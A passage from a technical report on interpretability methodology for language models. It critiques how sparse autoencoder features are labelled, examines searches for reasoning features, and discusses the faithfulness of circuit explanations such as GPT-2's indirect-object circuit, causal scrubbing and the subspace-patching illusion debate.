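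In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these collections would have had good reason to be confident in a label based on it.

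Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, but for only 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The figure for random directions in BERT's activation space was 82%, about the same as for neurons, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit.

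Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the far end of the same direction falls among different sentences in each collection. Some patterns probably depended on who was annotating, since the average number of patterns per set ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

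Some directions did have a stable meaning. In a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far above chance. Most of these words were very common, such as "can" and "is".

### What the top examples leave out

Top examples also include only texts on which the feature fired. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might fire only on harmful requests and still miss most of them. Tian, Tian and Hu measured such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fires, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the feature fire.

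The features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small open-weight model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples, so flaws in the new texts do not explain the failures.

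About 6% of the well-explained features missed at least half of the new texts. This test is lenient because the new texts imitate the old ones and will often repeat their key words. A feature that detects the word "watermelon" could get a perfect score. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude rare features and those that did not fire reliably on shortened snippets, which removed up to 79% of the features in the widest SAEs.

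Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate where a narrower one does. Training rewards sparsity, and leaving "math" inactive when "algebra" is active makes the code sparser. The "math" feature then misses some algebra text, which a reader wouldn't guess from its examples.

Descriptions can also draw on more of a feature's activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes a description up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. A second model then predicts from the description where the feature fires. The test includes hard negatives, which are texts where the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does. These expose descriptions that are too broad, but they separate a concept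 from its words only if the neighbouring feature happens to differ in that respect.

### Searching for a feature of reasoning

Written reasoning has a recognisable vocabulary, which makes it a hard case for specificity. Several groups had looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning transcripts with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the features that this method selects. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions:

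- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not fire on other text merely because the text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: its activation changes little when someone rewords the reasoning and keeps the logic.

Comparing the two kinds of text tests only reasoning specificity, and a detector for "wait" could easily pass.

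Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$,

$$d = \frac{\bar a^{\,R} - \bar a^{\,NR}}{s_{\text{pooled}}},$$

where $\bar a^{\,R}$ and $\bar a^{\,NR}$ are the average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning text and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is their pooled standard deviation. The 100 highest-ranking features became the candidates. In the 14 main configurations of model, layer and dataset, their average $d$ lay between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did distinguish the two kinds of text.

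For each candidate, Ma and colleagues then found the words that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. Three words were usually enough to raise the activation. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded in the 14 main configurations. Ma and colleagues give this range for all 22 configurations, but the other eight, which use three more models and two other ranking methods, widen it to 43–96%.

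These percentages include weak responses. A candidate counted if the most effective of eight ways of inserting the words raised its activation by a $d$ of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect. Only 23 to 66% of candidates in the main configurations showed a large effect, a $d$ of 0.8 or more, and no more than 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the candidates' median activation from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on real reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, almost the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate it.

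Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples to the candidate features that did not respond to inserted words, testing up to 20 features from each configuration. They gave Gemini each feature's top words and examples, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote non-reasoning texts with the pattern and reworded reasoning texts to avoid it. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A reworded text counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round.

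None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met all three conditions, nor did any of the 126 in the other configurations. One feature in Gemma-3-4B, for example, fired on advice to hikers who "first need to navigate the steep ridge", but not on a reworded passage of reasoning about image captioning. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects sentences that begin with a purpose ("To cross...") and continue with words such as "first", "then" and "need".

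Some of these counterexamples are unconvincing. The advice to hikers describes a plan, and Wang and colleagues count planning as a kind of reasoning. Some of the reworded texts also lost the reasoning. In one original, the writer works out which areas of artificial intelligence have seen the most recent progress, while the reworded version only reports that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A feature for reasoning should not activate on the reworded version. Gemini also made the final classification, and a search with up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample might find counterexamples to almost any feature. Running the same search on features whose meaning is undisputed would show how often it wrongly rejects a feature.

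The study therefore gives strong evidence that choosing features by comparing reasoning with other text picks out many that detect stock phrases, but weaker evidence that none of the candidates track reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B along its top three candidate features, adding each direction at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues call these changes "minimal" in their abstract, which fits only the third feature. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment used only one, very large steering strength.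 It shows that these directions can disrupt the model, but it is weak evidence about whether they represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues also consider steering an unreliable test of that.

### Why a sparse code would favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears with the same strength $a$ in every reasoning text. The vector $g$ stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, varies equally in $k-1$ other directions, and has an average squared length of 1, so $b$ sets its overall strength. The model gives the SAE an ideal dictionary $W$ that contains exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles. The code $z$ minimises

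$$\lVert h - Wz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total size of the coefficients.

Because the directions are at right angles, each coefficient has its own separate optimum. If $h$ has a component $x$ along some direction, the best coefficient minimises $(x-z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. The solution moves $x$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to exactly zero if $x$ was no larger than $\lambda/2$ to begin with. The cue sits in a single direction and loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varying part divides the same total energy (squared length) among $k-1$ directions, so its component along any one of them has a standard deviation of only $\sigma = b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The more directions it has, the smaller these components become, while the threshold stays where it is. Their ratio is

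$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{\sigma} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Averaging over the normal distribution gives the energy of the varying part that survives in the code:

$$2b^2\left[(1+u^2)\bigl(1-\Phi(u)\bigr) - u\,\phi(u)\right] \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The upper bound follows from the inequality $1-\Phi(u) \le \phi(u)/u$. For $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the share of energy that survives is as follows.

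| Directions in the varying part ($k-1$) | $u$ | Upper bound | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 144 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

A cue of equal strength ($a = b$) keeps $0.75^2$, or 56%, of its energy in both cases.

Many SAEs keep the $K$ largest coefficients instead of penalising their size. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for these SAEs: with $k$ directions, the surviving share is at most $\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\log(2(k-1))+2\right)$. This bound takes many more directions to have an effect than the one for a size penalty. With $K=10$, it is 93% for 144 directions and about 2% for 10,000.

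A real SAE has to learn its dictionary, and its encoder only approximates the best code. It might learn directions that each cover a common type of reasoning. Equal variation in every direction is also the least favourable case. If a few directions held most of the variation, the SAE would keep them much as it keeps the cue.

A more basic problem with the conclusion about words is that nothing in the mathematics makes $v_1$ a word. Since $g$ averages to zero, $a v_1$ contains whatever all the reasoning texts have in common, including any internal signal that the model is reasoning. The theorem shows that sparse codes favour what is constant over what varies in many directions. It predicts word detectors only if we also assume that the constant part of reasoning is its vocabulary. Ma and colleagues present the model as a motivation for their experiments, and it shouldn't be treated as more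 than that.

### How strict the standard should be

One objection is that the test demands too much of a single feature. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be distributed across many features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports results that fit this possibility. It compares average feature activations between two classes of examples derived from a reward signal, and finds consistent but modest differences across many features. One of the most discriminating features fires on mathematical symbols, and another fires on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", along with common function words.

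If reasoning is distributed in this way, every feature could be a phrase detector while some combination of them tracks reasoning. The results of Ma and colleagues would then count against the labels of individual features but leave open whether the model represents reasoning. Anyone who proposes a combination still has to test it by inserting words and rewording texts, because probes also combine many directions and some probes followed layout or vocabulary.

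Another objection is that words such as "wait" may be part of how a model reasons. A reasoning model reads its own earlier output, so writing "wait" could prompt it to check a step. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied features active just before the word. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, in this case a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and its base model. From 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" as the next token and the 50 that most lowered it.

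Steering along some of these features changed the kind of reasoning that followed. In the worked example, the model started again from the beginning, expressed doubt or looked for another solution. Many of the features that promote "wait" had no such effect, and strengthening them soon produced "wait wait wait". On 100 mathematics problems, baseline accuracy was 81%. Steering along three features that lower the probability of "wait" gave 79 to 84%, and steering along one that raises it gave 61%. None of the four made the answers noticeably more accurate, though all four made them longer, by 21 to 45%.

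Studies of the words themselves also disagree. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) cites a finding that words such as "hmm" and "wait" carry an unusually large amount of information about the final answer, but its own analysis finds that they can trap a model in repeated checking. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) prevents models from generating these words and reports that they reason more efficiently as a result. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reviews this work and describes such gains as occurring "in some settings".

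A feature that also fires on "Please wait by the entrance" is a feature for the word "wait", even if that word helps a model to reason. That may be an accurate and useful explanation, just as "it classifies by colour" was for some of the image networks described earlier. The claim that the word then makes the model check its reasoning needs its own experiment.

### Features read from weights or built from longer passages

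In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret features from the network's weights, without using example texts. Every SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. Comparing the encoder vector with the model's representation of each input token shows which tokens tend to switch the feature on. Multiplying the decoder vector by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores shows which next tokens the feature promotes.

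Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its scores concentrate on few tokens. On average, 24 to 26% of features in two Gemma 2 models passed on the output side, though this share depends on cut-offs they chose after inspecting samples. They then ablated passing features and compared each with a control feature of matched size that fired at the same position. The passing feature had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88 to 100% of pairs.

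This is good evidence that the features promote those tokens, but not that they represent a concept beyond the words, because the criterion is based on whether the tokens are related, and even similar spelling counts in a feature's favor. One feature that passed promotes "ex", "Ex", "EX" and "exh", which have little in common except their letters. The method explicitly describes a feature's connection to words and doesn't infer a concept from them.

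The weights also reveal roles that have no natural name, such as influencing where the next layer's attention heads attend. When Liu and Deng ablated features whose weights indicated a narrow focus on this role, attention changed by a median of at least 43 times as much as it did for matched controls. Labeling such a feature from its top examples would give it a topic and miss its effect on attention.

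Other researchers have changed what the SAE encodes. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), each code covers a whole reasoning step. Its features predict properties such as a step's correctness better than token-level features do, but this evidence comes from probes and has the same limits as other probe results. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary passages of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B. Their Mean-Chunk version encodes the average activation over a passage, so a single "wait" in a 128-token passage contributes directly to only one of the 128 activations averaged, though later activations may still carry traces of it. A Cross-Chunk version predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage, which favours what the two passages share over the exact wording of either.

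A language model judged 1,000 random features from each SAE, using ten strong examples of each feature from different documents. A feature counted as high-level if one concept covered at least six of the ten examples and no rule about surface form was enough to explain them. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE.

Wang and colleagues also tested specificity directly, for backtracking, planning and three other kinds of reasoning. They chose one feature for each kind, fixed its threshold, and tested it on three versions of 100 new passages: the original, one that kept the reasoning but removed the usual words, and one that kept the words but removed the reasoning. With the usual words removed, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected less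 than 5%.

The comparison favours the new method, however, because the words to be removed or kept included those that most strongly trigger the token-level features. Nobody looked for the chunk-level features' triggers, which might include a style or a type of event. A language model wrote all the passages, so the features may also have responded to its writing habits. Wang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that real searches often involve reasoning without cue words. That is a good argument for the test's practical value, but it doesn't make the test of specificity equal for both methods.

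Their combined score for all five kinds of reasoning averages two rates: how often a feature detects reasoning without the associated words, and how often it stays inactive when the words appear without the reasoning. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, which combines the aims of Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, so the chunk-level features are better than the token-level ones but still far from specific to reasoning. A fairer test would use counterexamples built for each feature from the texts that activate it most, as Ma and colleagues did.

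## Sufficiency: does the proposed part reproduce the behaviour?

Proposing a circuit means claiming that a certain set of components can carry out a whole task. This is a more ambitious claim than a feature's label, which describes only one direction in a network. The circuit is sufficient if the network still performs the task when everything else is ablated, but this result holds only for the inputs and ablation method that researchers used.

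### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness measures how closely the isolated circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. A common form is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $G$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with the circuit ablated as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all.

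When a task has one right and one wrong answer, $m$ is usually the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. A difference of 3.5 makes the right answer about $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ times as probable as the wrong one. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated network 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then $f = (2.9-0.5)/(3.5-0.5) = 0.8$. Some studies leave out $m(\varnothing)$ and report $m(C)/m(G)$, which here is 0.83. Leaving it out makes a bigger difference for a poor circuit. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.1 scores 0.2 on the full formula and 0.31 on the simple ratio.

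The score can exceed 1 because some components push the output away from the right answer. If the circuit omits them, its logit difference might rise to 4.1, which gives $f = 1.2$. That circuit is as far from the network's behaviour as one that scores 0.8. A negative score means the circuit does worse than the fully ablated network, for instance because it favours the wrong answer.

### The indirect-object circuit

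The standard example is a circuit for the sentence about Mary and John from the start of this report. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the task indirect object identification and uses sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of these sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

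Wang and colleagues claim that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They attribute these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | Claimed role when "John" is the repeated name |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy "John" to the position just after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
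| Induction | Record the same thing by another route, using what the Previous Token heads copied |
| S-Inhibition | At the end of the sentence, pass on this record and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Copy the name if researchers ablate the Name Movers |

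They found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they patched the connection from every earlier head to the components they had already identified, and kept the heads whose patches reduced the logit difference most. They then tested the roles of individual heads. For example, a Name Mover that attends to a name should make that name a likely output. The name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

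To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full network's. This percentage is a simple ratio that leaves out the baseline $m(\varnothing)$, which should be near zero here because the averages contain almost no information about which name is right.

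However, Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in this test. When they separately ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLPs running. A smaller circuit without the Negative and Backup heads came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, closer than the circuit they proposed. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, which is one reason they also tested completeness and minimality.

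### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that researchers make when they ablate a circuit:

- the size of the units, from whole layers down to single neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes (components), edges (connections between two components) or whole paths from input to output;
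- the replacement value, which can be zero, noise, an average, or an activation from another input, known as resampling;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one;
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices when testing faithfulness. It then repeated the test for the indirect-object circuit with different choices. An accompanying post of the same name gives some of the figures.

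| Test of the indirect-object circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Original test: nodes, averages, selected positions | 87% |
| Edges instead of nodes | Close to 150% on average |
| Resampling instead of averages | Lower |
| All positions instead of selected ones | Lower |
| More sentences in each average | Higher |
| A ratio for each prompt, then the average of the ratios | Much higher |

The change from nodes to edges is the most troubling, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Ablating only nodes leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those the explanation omits, such as a direct connection from a Previous Token head to a Name Mover. Ablating edges tests the circuit they described. That circuit's output then favours the right name much more strongly than the full network's does, so the explanation must be missing something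 that normally weakens that effect.

An example with two prompts shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. If the full network's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5, the ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the two ratios, 88% and 500%, is 294%. Some real prompts scored above 10,000%. Near-zero denominators probably explain much of that, but not the wide spread in the middle half of the scores. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores also differed systematically between the two orders of names, and Franco and colleagues later found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two orders.

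Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One recalls which of three sports a player is known for. When activations are replaced with averages, a fully ablated model is right about a third of the time, by chance. With resampling it is never right, because the replacement activations come from a prompt about a player of a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored zero under resampling. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which set out to locate the recall of facts, not to find a complete circuit.

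Miller and colleagues argue that there often isn't a best ablation, since the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which erases the positions, but not under resampling, which replaces them with identical ones. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and its three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and ablated edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

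Averaging and resampling can hide a model's reliance on surface cues, because they leave in place whatever is constant across the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each template, so every ablated head still carried information about the template. Their 87% supports the claim that the circuit can choose between the two names when given one of these templates. It can't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, or whether it relies on the template to do so. Zero ablation would also test that step, but Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant.

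Automated circuit searches have a related problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that small changes to a search's input data or settings produce very different circuits. This 2025 study recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are, which would let readers see whether a high score belongs to one circuit or many different ones.

### Testing what the parts compute

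These experiments give evidence about where the computation happens, but none of them tests the descriptions in the right-hand column of the table of heads. Ablating everything else leaves the 26 heads doing whatever they normally do, so the score would be the same even if every description were wrong.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, describe a similar gap in research on whether networks represent probabilities. Earlier researchers had trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, frozen its hidden layer and connected that layer to a new network with a third cue. The new network combined all three cues optimally, which seemed to show that the hidden layer represented how uncertain the first two were. But a layer that copies its inputs would pass the same test, because the new network could compute the uncertainty from those copies. "Sufficiency"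 here refers to the information in a layer, not ablation, but in both cases a part can pass the test without doing what researchers think it does.

If GPT-2 small works by discarding repeated names and outputting the one left, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, and the model then preferred the wrong one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead. This supports the claim that the model detects duplicates. But the stated algorithm is incomplete, because it would have no name left to output when both names were repeated, and the model still chose correctly in most of those cases.

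Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis that specifies which property of the input each component of a network computes. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component checks only whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. If that is right, replacing the component's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't affect performance, because both lists start with a number greater than 3. If the component really responds to the sum of the numbers, which is 18 for the first list and 12 for the second, the replacement may well reduce performance. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. The procedure works back from the output, makes all the permitted replacements together and measures how much performance remains.

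Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The hypothesis was that two heads check the first condition and another head checks the second. More detailed versions also described how these heads get their information.

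The table shows the average log loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident errors heavily. Recovered performance is the faithfulness score, with $m$ equal to minus the loss and shuffled outputs as the baseline. The constant-guess row follows from the share of balanced strings in the data, 26%.

| What produces the prediction | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
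| Full network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Hypothesis with the two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but the count check also requires an opening parenthesis at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Detailed hypothesis for all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess of a 26% chance that the string is balanced | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Network's outputs, shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The second row's description of the counting heads is wrong because it omits that they also respond to whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. It still recovered 88%, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that a condition was missing. The wrong and correct descriptions agree on most strings, so most replacements made under the wrong one don't lower the score.

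A constant guess, which ignores the string altogether, would recover 87% on this scale, more than the detailed hypothesis's 72%. The baseline is a shuffled network that gives confident answers to the wrong strings, so almost anything less confident looks good by comparison. A score of 72% therefore doesn't mean that we understand most of the network. Accuracy is fairer to the detailed hypothesis, which gets 82% compared with 74% for the constant guess.

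The method was more informative about induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. In a two-layer language model, the usual simple account recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by adding further routes for information to the account, for instance by letting a head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. It is safer to use these scores to compare hypotheses on the same scale than to judge a hypothesis by its score alone. One of the method's developers later wrote that he didn't really know what the numbers meant and that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help with some further task.

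Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, as in the example of the two bits, because both allow exactly the same replacements. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* argues that it also can't separate algorithms that give the same outputs, but a reply points out that this depends on how much detail the hypothesis contains. If the hypothesis divides one sorting method into steps and assigns them to components, replacements based on those steps should disrupt a network that sorts by another method.

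### A direction that works without being used

Researchers also test smaller parts than heads and MLPs. They may claim that one direction in a component's activations holds a particular variable, and patch only along that direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on the original and donor inputs, the patched activation is

$$h + \left(v\cdot h' - v\cdot h\right)v.$$

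Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as though the variable had changed even if the network doesn't store the variable along $v$.

Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units. The units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. The third carries the number to the output. They then run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, which are $(5, 0, 5)$.

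| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is $v = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$. The activations differ along it by $4/\sqrt2$, entirely because of the first unit. Adding that difference along $v$ raises both of the first two units by 2. The increase in the first has no effect, but the increase in the second is doubled, which raises the output by 4, to 5. Patching along $v$ thus gives the same output as patching the third unit, even though neither of the first two units contributes anything when the network runs normally.

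Large networks have plenty of room for such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions inside it have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction representing which of the two names comes first in the indirect-object sentences. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They ran it inside layer 8's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer's attention heads.

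They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch makes the model output the wrong name. In the table, a 100% drop in the logit difference means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger drop means the wrong name's is higher.

| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers that became the wrong name |
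|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation did not change the answer, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half the logit difference. This is very hard to explain if the MLP normally supplies the information about name order, but it is expected if the patch activated something dormant. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction also eliminated most of its effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as a real representation of name order, partly because of further experiments on the mechanism.

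### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the measurements and got similar results themselves, with interchange-intervention accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They object to calling the result an illusion.

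Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the third unit obviously carries the number. But the output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so even this unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patch with the remaining part alone, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies this good direction as illusory.

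The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives an output of 5. But the illusory direction then gives 5 as well, because this network's output depends on a single direction, so the connected part of every candidate points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the good one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't tell the two apart in the small network. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output depends on 768 directions, so the connected parts of different candidates can point in different directions, which gives the test more to compare. The failure of the whole-MLP patch doesn't depend on this test.

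Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and so as poor evidence of an illusion. They point out that a large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't fit the experiment well, because the usual logit difference in these sentences is about 3.5, and 46.7% of that is about 1.6. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so three with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

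The criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed which fact a model recalled, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only produce the donor's answer, whatever the question. A direction that represents a variable should also work for pairs that were not used to find it.

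The two groups also disagree about what a successful patch shows. Wu and colleagues hold that a direction that changes the output reflects how the network's representations are arranged, and that methods should be able to find it. This is reasonable in the small network, because the three units are only one choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes can give the "illusory" direction the role of the third unit. In GPT-2 small, the same rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. The MLP direction can still be used to control the output, though only weakly, but an explanation based on it would name the wrong component as the one that normally tracks the order of names.

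Rejecting any patch that takes activations outside their normal range doesn't solve the problem. The patch along the illusory direction sets the second unit to 2, a value it never has on a real input. But the good patch produces (1, 0, 5), and the first and third units are always equal on real inputs. A rule against unfamiliar combinations would reject both patches, while the result of checking each unit separately depends on the choice of axes. Ablation has the same difficulty. Redwood Research prefers resampling because replacing activations with averages or zeros can put a network into states it doesn't normally reach, but resampling many components independently also creates combinations that no single input would produce.

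## Necessity: does the behaviour fail without it?

A part of a network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove that part. Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity, because the network may have another way to do the same thing. The result can also depend on how much researchers remove at once. GPT-2 small can't identify indirect objects without the eleven MLPs after its first layer, but no single one of the eleven is necessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated the model's MLPs one at a time, it still did well unless they ablated the first layer's MLP.

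### Completeness and minimality

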